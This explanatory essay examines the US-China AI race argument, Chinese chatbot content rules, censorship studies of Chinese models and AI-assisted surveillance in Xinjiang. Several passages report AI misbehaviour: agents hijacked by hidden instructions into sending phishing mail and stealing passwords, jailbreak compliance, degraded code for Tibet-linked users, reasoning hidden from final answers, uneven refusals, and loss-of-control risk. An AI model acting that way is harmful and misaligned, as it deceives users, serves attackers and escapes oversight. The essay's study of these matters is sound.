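# Would advanced AI controlled from China be authoritarian? The argument and the race it is used to justify

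## The two arguments and what each assumes

Since 2017, many American politicians, defense officials and technology executives have described artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest between the United States and China. They usually make two claims together. The first, the authoritarian-AI argument, is that advanced AI under Chinese control would reflect authoritarian values and concentrate power and wealth in the party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs). The second, the democratic-race framing, is that democracies must reach advanced AI before China does and then keep their lead. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, combined the two in a July 2024 op-ed, which GZERO Media, in *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, summarized as a race between democratic and authoritarian visions.

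Even if advanced AI controlled from China would be authoritarian, it does not follow that other countries should race to build it first. A person can be certain that a hostile government would misuse an engineered plague and still not want her own government to make one first. She might prefer a treaty or better defenses, or doubt that the hostile government is working on a plague at all. Supporters of the race can reply that AI is different because it is enormously useful and somebody is going to build it anyway. They may be right, but that is a separate argument with its own premises, which they would still have to defend after proving that AI controlled from China would be authoritarian.

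### Where the race language came from

On July 20, 2017, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) lists three dated goals. China was to match the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, up from a target of 150 billion for 2020. The drafters wanted a "first-mover advantage" and called AI "a new focus of international competition." They also admitted that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. None of the dated goals is to build AI that is generally more capable than humans, so the plan is better evidence of a wish to lead an industry than of a rush to build superhuman AI. The passage on policing and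 public order is more telling for the authoritarian-AI argument. In it, the drafters expected AI to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so help maintain social stability.

Six weeks later, on September 1, Vladimir Putin spoke about AI at an open lesson that more than a million Russian schoolchildren were expected to watch online, according to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere," he told them, "will become the ruler of the world." *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) notes that he also called a monopoly on AI "strongly undesirable" and promised that Russia would share its know-how if it led, though some outlets took his remark for a Russian plan of conquest. The remark supplied a slogan, but it is not evidence about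 Beijing's intentions. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) credits Putin with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* follows the language from there into American politics. In 2018, testifying to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, Facebook head Mark Zuckerberg said that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make American companies "fall behind Chinese competitors." In 2021, a national commission on AI led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI held defense contracts, took out a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling Donald Trump that "America Must Win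 the AI War." The article criticizes the race narrative and focuses on who profits from it, but grants that some of the narrative's advocates have legitimate concerns. The fact that people profit from these claims is a reason to check them, but it doesn't make them false.

By 2025 both Democrats and Republicans talked this way. Joe Biden insisted in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead the development of AI. At a Senate hearing that May, the Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race," and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said that "we want to win against China"; *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes both. In July 2025 the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" on the cover of its AI Action Plan, a tagline that Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) calls bold but uninspired. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI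 Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is much the same as what Putin had told the schoolchildren.

### What the authoritarian-AI argument assumes

Three premises support the claim about China. The *values premise* is that AI built in China will carry the party-state's values in its answers and actions. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Coons made a similar assumption about American AI at the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, when he suggested that AI with American values could guard against the spread of the "Chinese system." The *control premise* is that the party-state will command the advanced AI that Chinese companies build and will take most of the power and gains from it. The *permanence premise* is that whoever holds sufficiently advanced AI could dominate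 others and make their own rule permanent.

Values and control are easy to confuse. A developer trains a language model on a very large amount of text, then adjusts it by rewarding some answers and penalizing others. This gives the model dispositions, such as a tendency to discuss one subject frankly and to change the topic when a user raises another. People call these dispositions the model's values, but using the word doesn't imply that the model believes anything. Control is about which people or institutions give the model its instructions, which can retrain it or switch it off, and which own the computers.

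A model with no leanings of its own would still serve its owner's politics completely if it carried out every instruction exactly. It would write a defense of free speech or a list of likely dissidents on request. A researcher who tested it with questions about democracy would find nothing authoritarian in it. Yet a dictator would prefer it to a model with firm democratic habits, which might refuse to list dissidents, and perhaps even to one trained in party doctrine, which might be rigid when he needed flexibility.

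In practice, a model can also get its values from one country and be controlled from another. Anyone may download, run and modify an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A hospital in São Paulo that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines gets the dispositions the developer trained into it, at least until the hospital retrains it, but Beijing does not control the hospital's copy. The reverse can happen through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. A Chinese company that distilled an American model might copy some of its dispositions along with its abilities, and the party-state could still control the resulting model.

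Evidence for the two premises has to be assessed separately. A chatbot's evasions about the Tiananmen massacre of 1989 support the values premise but not the control premise. A law that let officials take over a company's data centers would support only the control premise. That premise has two parts that need separate proof, since a government could direct what a company's models do and still leave most of the profit with shareholders, customers and foreign users.

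The control premise also assumes that somebody in China will have learned how to make superhuman AI obey the party-state. Rendall and colleagues expect leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's, which fits the premise well. But they also describe the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Training rewards what a system does, but why the system does it remains largely unknown, so it may behave differently in use than in training. If that problem stays unsolved for the most capable systems, neither the doctrine that Chinese developers train into a model nor the orders that officials give it would determine what it did.

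The permanence premise is mostly about superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by comparison, would match the most competent humans at most such work. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner popularized the idea that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent in 2024. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes two conditions that would have to hold for the first country with superintelligence to gain a decisive military advantage over the others. Its military capability would have to increase very fast, because a gradual gain would give rivals time to build their own systems or to interfere. The new system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy its attacker's cities is hard to dominate. Experts disagree about whether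 that is possible. The political scientist James Fearon, whose view Rendall and colleagues report, thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence.

Permanent rule at home seems easier to achieve, because a government that used AI to watch and police its own citizens could make itself very hard to remove without disarming anyone abroad. Without the permanence premise, the argument is about a repressive government with better tools, which is still bad but might end as other dictatorships have. The premise also applies to whoever develops advanced AI first, not just China, which makes it awkward to use as a justification for the race.

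### What the race adds

The democratic-race framing includes all of the authoritarian-AI argument and needs four more premises. Each of those four could be false even if every claim about China is true.

The *rivalry premise* is that China is trying to reach the most advanced AI first. Chinese companies certainly build frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) or models close behind them, but this doesn't show that the state is racing toward superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is, because they see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race and no public sign that Beijing is trying to beat Washington to superintelligence. A critique quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) goes further and calls the story of two countries racing for dominance largely a fiction. It argues that the real race to AGI is between companies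 headquartered mostly in the United States. But public behavior is weak evidence of what a secretive government plans, and the 2017 plan does speak of first-mover advantage. Rendall and colleagues add that China may feel compelled to race if the American narrative takes hold, so Americans could make the premise true by acting on it.

The *feasibility premise* is that the United States and its allies can gain a lead large enough to matter and hold it. Their main instrument is export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), the US government first restricted particular firms, turned in October 2022 to the computing hardware behind frontier models, and added more restrictions in 2023 and 2024. How large the lead must be depends on the permanence premise.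 A few months might be decisive if capability arrives in a sudden leap, but even a lead of some years might decide little if capability grows steadily. Holding a lead is also harder than gaining one, since a follower can steal secrets or distill the leader's models.

The *stewardship premise* has two parts: that a democracy holding advanced AI would use it better, and that it would remain a democracy. Most people in democratic countries will accept the first part when they compare Washington and Beijing as they are now. The second part is harder to defend. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI system powerful enough to make a state dominant abroad would also give the people controlling it unprecedented power at home, probably more than democratic checks and balances could survive, and that a fast, secret project would give the public no say. The permanence premise strengthens this objection,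 because if superintelligence can make a ruler irremovable in Beijing, it can do so in Washington. The difference between the two systems would then depend on institutions that the technology itself may weaken.

The last assumption is the *cost premise*, that the dangers racing adds are smaller than the danger it averts. Rendall and colleagues list three added dangers: the rival may still win, the race may set off a war, and hurried developers may lose control of what they build. Supporters answer the last of these by saying that a comfortable lead would let the leader slow down at the critical moment and spend the time on safety. That works only if the lead is comfortable, so the cost premise depends partly on the feasibility premise. It also depends on how bad one thinks defeat would be. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall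 the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Wang also bought the newspaper page, and Schmidt chaired the national commission.

Someone can accept the premises about values, control and permanence and still reject the race. Suppose, with invented figures, that an American official believes a Chinese superintelligence would reflect party doctrine, obey the party's leaders and keep them in power permanently. She thinks that without a race there is a 20 percent chance of this dictatorship, and a separate 5 percent chance that somebody builds a superintelligence no one can control. She thinks a race would lower the chance of permanent dictatorship to 10 percent but raise the chance of losing control to 20 percent, because everyone would be in a hurry. If she considers the two outcomes equally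 bad, she should oppose the race, because it adds fifteen points of one risk and removes only ten of the other. A colleague who shares her opinion of the party, but thinks that hurry adds only three points of risk, should support it.

Real people hold positions close to hers. Rendall and colleagues say it is reasonable to fear that superintelligence could enable enduring totalitarian rule, but they still advise the United States to avoid provoking a race. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The Hopium Wars* that the plan for a coalition of democracies to pull ahead of China is a mistake "irrespective of one's ethical or geopolitical preferences," because he expects that in such a race "the only winners will be machines."

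## What Chinese content rules require and how Chinese models answer

Chinese law supports the values premise, at least for a model's answers. In July 2023 several ministries issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the main rules for public chatbots and image generators. Article 4 requires everyone who provides or uses such a service to "uphold the Core Socialist Values." These are twelve ideals the Party has promoted since 2012, including patriotism, harmony, freedom and democracy, and the Party decides what each one means. According to tportal's *Kineski AI chatbotovi izbjegavaju politička pitanja, mijenjaju temu ili ponavljaju službene stavove*, the rules also forbid companies to generate material that could incite subversion or damage the state's image. A company whose service could mobilize the public must also pass a safety review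 and register its algorithms with the internet regulator.

The rules do not cover companies, universities and other institutions that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can build a model for its own research, or sell one only to foreigners, without having to comply with Article 4. But Chinese companies tend to offer the same models at home and abroad, so a foreign user often gets a model that its developer prepared to meet the domestic rules.

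### The test a chatbot has to pass

Engineers can't measure a model's patriotism, so the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) expresses that duty as risks and percentages. The current version, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. The T means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but it is meant partly to support registration and testing, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to get a chatbot approved. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

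The rules list 31 risks. Eight count as violations of the core socialist values, including incitement to subvert state power, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and harm to the national image. The other 23 cover discrimination, business misconduct, violations of personal rights and poor answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A lawyer at an American AI company would find much of this familiar, but not the ban on harming the national image, since it could cover accurate reporting.

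| What the company prepares | Minimum size | What the model must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 10,000 terms, with at least 200 for each of the eight values risks; weekly updates | No score; the company uses the list for filtering |
| Test questions on all 31 risks | 2,000; monthly updates | At least 90% of sampled answers free of every risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500; monthly updates | Refuses at least 95% of a sample |
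| Questions the model should answer | 500; monthly updates | Refuses no more than 5% of a sample |

The 90 percent requirement is in the main text, but the list sizes and refusal rates come from an appendix marked "for reference."

Because of the last row, a company can't meet the standard by making its model refuse all questions about China. The questions a model should answer must include some on China's political system, history, image and "heroic martyrs." A model that deflects all of them fails, and so does one that answers them in ways the graders consider harmful. The easiest way to pass both tests is probably to train the model to answer such questions as an official would.

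Suppose a company in Hangzhou is preparing a chatbot and has to decide how it should handle the question "What happened in Tiananmen Square on June 4, 1989?" The list of risks names no historical events, so the company has to classify the question itself. It starts with the training data. Before collecting text from a website, it checks a random sample, and if more than 5 percent contains illegal or "unhealthy" material, it must not collect anything from that site. An overseas Chinese news archive with many accounts of the massacre would probably fail this check. The company then filters the text it has collected, using keywords, automatic classifiers and human checks. When inspectors read at least 4,000 items by hand, at least 96 percent should be acceptable.

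Next, employees write or label example answers to sensitive questions, a reviewer approves every one, and the company trains the model on them. The company then has to put the Tiananmen question into a test bank. If the question is listed among those to refuse, the model should almost always decline it. If a milder version, perhaps about Chinese politics in the 1980s, is listed among those to answer, the model's answer has to pass the content check. An account of soldiers firing on protesters might count as harming the national image, while a sentence about the government restoring stability would not. After the launch, the company screens what users type and must suspend service to people who keep entering forbidden material.

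A model could pass the content test despite failing many questions about the eight values risks. The minimum figures require only 400 of the 2,000 test questions to concern those risks, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 200 of them. A model could fail half of those and still reach 90 percent if all its other answers were acceptable, although the refusal test might catch it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which published the English translation of the standard, also doubts that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so fast. Finding out how the models answer therefore requires testing them directly.

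### Refusals, omissions and false answers

A chatbot can suppress a subject by refusing to answer, leaving out facts or saying something false. Users notice a refusal but are less likely to notice an omission, and a false answer can leave them worse informed than before they asked.

Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton found all of these in a study for the journal *PNAS Nexus*. They put 145 politically sensitive questions, in both Chinese and English, to four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five Western ones, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Forsal's *Chińskie vs. zachodnie AI* says they drew the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, human rights reports and terms blocked on Chinese Wikipedia. Some models refused by disputing that the person in the question existed. When asked about internet censorship, models left out the Great Firewall,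 the system that blocks foreign websites. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who died in Chinese custody, as a Japanese scientist. tportal reports inaccuracy rates of about 8 percent for BaiChuan and ChatGLM and 22 percent for DeepSeek, which was more than twice the rate of comparable foreign models.

Pan and Xu think government regulation is a key cause of these differences, but accept that it may not be the only one. State media produce a large part of the Chinese text online, so a model could pick up official phrases without anybody ordering it to. A study published in *Nature* in May 2026 suggests this effect is strong. According to The Gold Report's *The Surprising Way China's Censorship Is Shaping American AI*, the researchers tested two of Anthropic's Claude models and two OpenAI systems, and all four came much closer to Beijing's position when questioned in Chinese.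 No Chinese regulator had approved those models, so a difference between a model's Chinese and English answers is weak evidence of deliberate censorship. Refusals are better evidence, because a model is unlikely to learn to decline a question about a Nobel laureate just from reading state newspapers.

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Party narratives as the American models did. The test used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, a defense technology site. DeepSeek was clearly worse, but most of its answers did not repeat misleading talking points. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that in one dataset DeepSeek V3.1 matched them in 5 percent of its English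 answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, against 2 to 3 percent for the American models.

That December CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. CAISI used more questions and talking points this time, so the scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Kimi agreed with about 26 percent of the Party's talking points in Chinese, roughly the same as DeepSeek's most censored model, but with only 7 percent in English and fewer still in Spanish and Arabic. People who use the model in different languages could therefore form quite different impressions of how political it is.

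CAISI has an interest in the outcome. Donald Trump's AI Action Plan had called for tests of how closely Chinese models follow state narratives, and the DeepSeek report described such models as "adversary AI," according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*. But academics with no such instructions found the same pattern. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, a review by the Central European think tank CEIAS, describes a 2025 study in which Party slogans appeared in DeepSeek-R1's answers about culture and tourism as well as politics, and another in which DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin significantly more favorably than Western models did.

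CAISI did not repeat the narrative test in its 2026 evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so figures for recent models come from other sources. In September 2026 the German AI company Aleph Alpha published a test covering 967 sensitive topics. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers in 17 to 41 percent of cases. Otherwise they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. Aleph Alpha builds competing models. It also tested topics that Chinese models tend to avoid, so these figures describe the most censored subjects rather than political questions in general. In October CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen avoided Tiananmen and Winnie the Pooh, whom Chinese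 internet users have long compared to Xi.

Not every Chinese model behaves like this. For the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models. When he asked GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Beijing company Z.ai, whether China violates human rights, it answered yes and said that the United Nations, journalists and academics had documented the violations extensively. A developer in China can evidently release a model that says this, so the rules probably don't determine everything a Chinese model says.

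DeepSeek-R1 and similar models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so researchers can look for censorship there too. In a 2025 audit, researchers tested R1 with 646 prompts on subjects known to be sensitive for Chinese censors. Sensitive material often appeared in the reasoning but was softened or left out of the answer. In those cases the model had the information, so missing training data can't explain the omission. Training had made certain material less likely to appear in the final text, but the audit doesn't establish that the model was hiding anything in the way a person would.

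### Hosted chatbots, downloaded weights and retraining

Anyone who uses a Chinese chatbot through the company's own website or app may run into censorship from two sources. One is the model's training, whose effects are stored in its weights, or trained parameters. The other is the software around the model, which can block a question or remove an answer the model has already started to write. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes real-time censorship in tests of three hosted Chinese chatbots, including Baidu's and Alibaba's. Although the testers set the accounts' location to New York, all three chatbots kept strictly to official narratives when questioned in simplified Chinese.

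Downloading a model's weights removes the company's filters but not the effects of its training. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* gives examples of both filtering and training. DeepSeek refused a question about June 4, 1989, and a copy running on a user's own machine repeated propaganda. The R1dacted study, which CEIAS also reviews, found censorship in locally run R1 weights. For models that run on phones and other devices, the Standardization Administration of China tells companies to include a keyword filter and update it whenever the device goes online. A hospital or newspaper abroad that downloads only the weights doesn't get this filter, but it may not know that the model itself still censors some answers.

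Whoever has the weights can also retrain them. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further on questions about subjects the Party censors. Perplexity reported that the new version answered these questions and that its reasoning was about as good as the original's. Perplexity was assessing its own product, and a test on known topics can't show that it found every censored topic. Still, an outside company could change the answers a good deal without access to DeepSeek's training data.

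Another American company, CTGT, instead distilled a model from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that when the researchers asked both models about Uyghur detention camps, DeepSeek's answered that there was no evidence the camps existed, while CTGT's answered that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities." CTGT had designed its model for financial work, which might explain why it did not inherit DeepSeek's politics. The company sells customized models and would benefit if customers worried less about where a model's training data came from, although it says it does not use Chinese models in the ones it sells.

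Both cases count against a strong version of the values premise, in which a model stays loyal to the Party whoever runs it. If a small company can retrain a model to remove its politics, then a model's politics depend on whoever last trained it. Beijing could also take an open American model and train party doctrine into it. But the party-state has no reason to remove the censorship from the copies it runs itself.

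### Western models and the order on neutrality

American companies also decide what their models will and won't say. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI acknowledged that when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, the model might search for what Musk or the company had said on the subject. The influence is usually less personal. A study by the board that reviews Meta's content decisions found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were all less willing to criticize authoritarian governments than democratic ones. In a test The Gold Report describes, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote protest flyers against Trump and King Charles III but refused to write them against Xi and the king of Thailand.

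Nicolas Suzor, the law professor who led the study, thinks part of the cause is a safety feature meant to protect users in countries where insulting the head of state can mean prison. He also thinks the companies paid too little attention to the problem. Anthropic told *The Wall Street Journal* that its newer models refuse less often without good reason. An American company's well-meant rule had made its model more careful about criticizing Xi than Trump. An American model may therefore answer more freely than a Chinese one on most subjects and still protect authoritarian rulers from criticism.

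The US government also sets standards for what models should say. On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which means a model should give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which means developers should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma.

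Under both the order and the Chinese rules, officials decide which political content counts as a defect, but the penalties are very different. An American company that ignores the order may lose federal customers but can still sell the same model to everyone else, including people who want it to criticize the president. A Chinese company that breaks the content rules may not be able to offer its chatbot to the public at all. The gap could narrow, because a company that wants government contracts may find it cheaper to change its model for all customers than to maintain two. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, is also considering a rule that would make AI companies disclose political or ideological bias they have programmed into their products. Disclosure is milder than a ban, but the commission would have to decide what counts as bias.

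### From censored answers to authoritarian conduct

Most of the evidence so far is about what chatbots say, but the authoritarian-AI argument is about systems that might one day run offices, laboratories or weapons with little supervision. A model that avoids the subject of Tiananmen may still do a company's accounts honestly. Supporters of the argument can reply that rewarding a model for protecting the Party's reputation in conversation might also give it a general tendency to protect the Party, which could matter a great deal once the model manages an archive or decides whose complaint gets an answer.

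An experiment by the American security company CrowdStrike gives this reply some support. With neutral requests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19 percent of the time, a figure CEIAS also gives. When the researchers told it that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to about 27 percent, although they had not asked about Tibetan politics. They thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to sabotage such users and suspected an accidental side effect of its political training. Whether or not the effect was intended, a Tibetan engineer would get worse code, so political training can affect more than speech. But writing careless code is very different from planning to serve the Party.

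*Hawkish AI?*, by Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, tested DeepSeek on more than 400 international crisis scenarios. DeepSeek's choices resembled those of models that earlier studies had found prone to escalation. An adviser with this tendency would be dangerous in a real crisis. But other models share it, and a democracy's adviser could have it too, so the result is weak evidence that Chinese training produces authoritarian conduct.

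In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt to get around a model's refusals. The American models complied with 8 percent. CAISI also hid hostile instructions in the material given to agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Agents based on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow those instructions. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

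These agents took real steps, so the tests are closer to autonomous conduct than questions about history are. But they measured how readily the agents obeyed a stranger. A model that helps any criminal who finds the right wording is dangerous, but it would help a dissident or a foreign spy just as readily. It doesn't favor the Party, so the result does little to support the values premise.

The gap has also changed quickly, at least in some areas. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. No publicly known hijacking attack worked on it. But it never refused on 10 tasks that required it to develop working attacks on software without an openly malicious purpose, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI tested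 the American models with their companies' extra filters and GLM-5.2 without any, because a person who downloads the weights gets none. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either.

Chinese institutions worry about the same weaknesses. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests that CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, ran on 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025. The institute rated nine as medium risk, three as low risk and one as "controllable risk." Weak safeguards look more like a problem Chinese developers are still working on than a policy.

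To test the inference directly, researchers could give Chinese and Western models of similar ability the same job with the same instructions. For example, each model could run a city's complaints office where some residents accuse local officials of corruption. The researchers would count how often each model passed those residents' names to the police, buried their complaints or changed the records. They would repeat the experiment with a retrained copy of each Chinese model and with a fictional government in place of China's. If the Chinese models protected the officials more often and the retrained copies did not, political training would be the likely cause. Ozerov took a step in this direction by running his questions with and without an agent harness, the software that lets a model use tools, and by separately giving the models some tasks that touched on politics only indirectly.

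Even a clear result from such a test would apply mainly to models trained under the public content rules. The most capable systems might never come under those rules, because a company could keep a model for its own research, or an army or ministry could build one for its own use, without offering it to the public.

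## How the Chinese state already uses AI for surveillance and policing

By 2017 the police in Xinjiang, a region in northwestern China, were using the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a system built entirely for them. It gathered information about residents and sent officials the names of people to investigate. In March 2016 a state-owned military contractor, China Electronics Technology Group, had announced that it would build a program to predict terrorism from data on citizens' everyday behavior. The party-state fully controlled IJOP, so the system's record is better evidence of how officials use such tools than any test of a chatbot.

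Much of what outsiders know about the police surveillance system in Xinjiang comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organization obtained a November 2017 version of the phone app that officials used and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. The investigators had no password and never connected to the police servers, so they could see what officials had to collect and report, but not how the central computers worked.

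### From a flag to a detention

Officials visited homes and entered each resident's height, blood type, political affiliation and car color into the platform. Cameras, some with facial recognition, and checkpoints recorded where people went, and "wifi sniffers" picked up the identifying addresses of their phones and computers. The platform also drew on electricity, gas station and parcel delivery records. In a related campaign, the authorities took DNA samples, fingerprints and iris scans from all residents aged 12 to 65. Police could link all of this to a person's national identity number.

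The app listed 36 types of people who needed special attention. Some types involved violence, such as people with a relative who had died setting off a bomb. Others covered people who had returned from abroad, stopped using a smartphone, seldom used their front door or collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm," and the list ended with a catch-all type, "other." Officials also had to record whether a person used any of 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp.

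When the platform found something irregular, it sent an "investigative mission" to an official's phone. If a man had moved into a new district, for example, the official had to find out when and why he came, enter the names and phone numbers of people connected to him, and mark whether he seemed suspicious. Such checks could lead to detention. A woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Inzhu said that officials found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He explained that phones came with it in the foreign country where he lived, and she sent him the receipt, but the authorities took him to a political education camp shortly afterwards.

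Between June 19 and June 25, 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in four southern prefectures as suspicious, according to the Autonomous Regional Party Committee's leaked *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017). Officials sent 15,683 of them, almost two thirds, to "education and training," the official name for the camps. They criminally detained 706 and put 2,096 under preventive surveillance. They could not detain another 5,508 for the time being. Some local figures don't add up to the totals, so the numbers are best read as approximate.

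Inkyfada's *China Cables* (2019) reports that the Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news" and said the camps were vocational training centers. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, which coordinated the reporting, had linguists and experts check the documents. One of them, James Mulvenon, a specialist in authenticating classified Chinese documents, found that the documents matched the official templates exactly.

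*The Karakax List* analyzes another leaked document, which names 311 people from one county who had spent time in the camps. All of them were related to someone who had gone abroad and not come back. This fits the app, which had "linked to those abroad" as one of its 36 types. But the list covers only people who were interned, so we can't tell from it how many residents with relatives abroad the authorities left alone.

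### How much of the work AI did

Much of the platform seems to have run on simple conditional rules. One rule, which a programmer could have written decades ago, required an official to investigate any driver who was not the car's registered owner. The clearest use of AI was face recognition. The app, for example, had a feature from the Chinese company Face++ that checked whether a person matched the photograph on an identity card. Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the central system used anything more advanced, and suspected that it was less sophisticated than officials claimed.

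People gathered most of the remaining information. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 cadres from government agencies, state companies and public institutions to visit residents regularly and report on them. One official complained that colleagues had worked so hard to keep up with the platform that their eyes were red. Superiors also monitored officials through the app, which scored how well they completed their tasks.

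The platform also made mistakes that officials had to sort out in person. In the bulletin, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee complained that flagged people had moved away, used phones registered to somebody else or carried the identity documents of the dead. It told local officials to go from house to house until they had resolved such cases, then to enter anyone they considered unreliable into the platform for further monitoring, which could lead to more visits.

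*2028* (2026), by the American AI company Anthropic, argues that surveillance technology in Xinjiang enabled repression "at a scale that humans alone could not achieve." That is partly right, since no police force could compare millions of phone, car and electricity records by hand. But the platform still needed an enormous number of people to make visits, and a government willing to intern a man over a messaging app. Under Mao Zedong, the police could detain anyone who left their registered place of residence, even without computers. The modern economy, however, needs workers to move around, and the technology helped officials restrict the people they distrusted while letting others travel. Mao's police could not have done this nearly as well.

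Language models could take over some of this labor. In 2017, an official had to type a description of each suspicious person, and somebody had to read it. A model could read all of these reports, translate private messages and compare what different relatives had said. Anthropic predicts that frontier models will make the methods used in Xinjiang cheaper and more pervasive, and that powerful AI may remove a ruler's dependence on human enforcers. The company also wants tighter limits on its Chinese competitors, but its prediction is plausible where reading and sorting slow the police down. In the week the bulletin describes, however, the platform had already flagged thousands of people whom officials could not yet detain, so using a model to read reports would mostly have added names to that list.

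### Facial recognition and protest

Xinjiang is an extreme case, and its camps make it hard to tell what the technology achieved by itself. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied the whole country in *AI-tocracy*. They took 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news articles. They then searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial-recognition AI, and found 28,023 by police and other security agencies.

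The researchers first asked whether unrest led the police to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much a figure varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

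It was harder to find out whether the purchases reduced later protest. The police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make the technology look as if it caused protests. To avoid this problem, the researchers used the weather, which the police can't control. On a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm or poor visibility can affect whether a protest happens in a particular city. The researchers used 18 weather measurements to predict unrest, then checked whether weather equally favorable to protest led to less unrest in places where the police already had more facial recognition.

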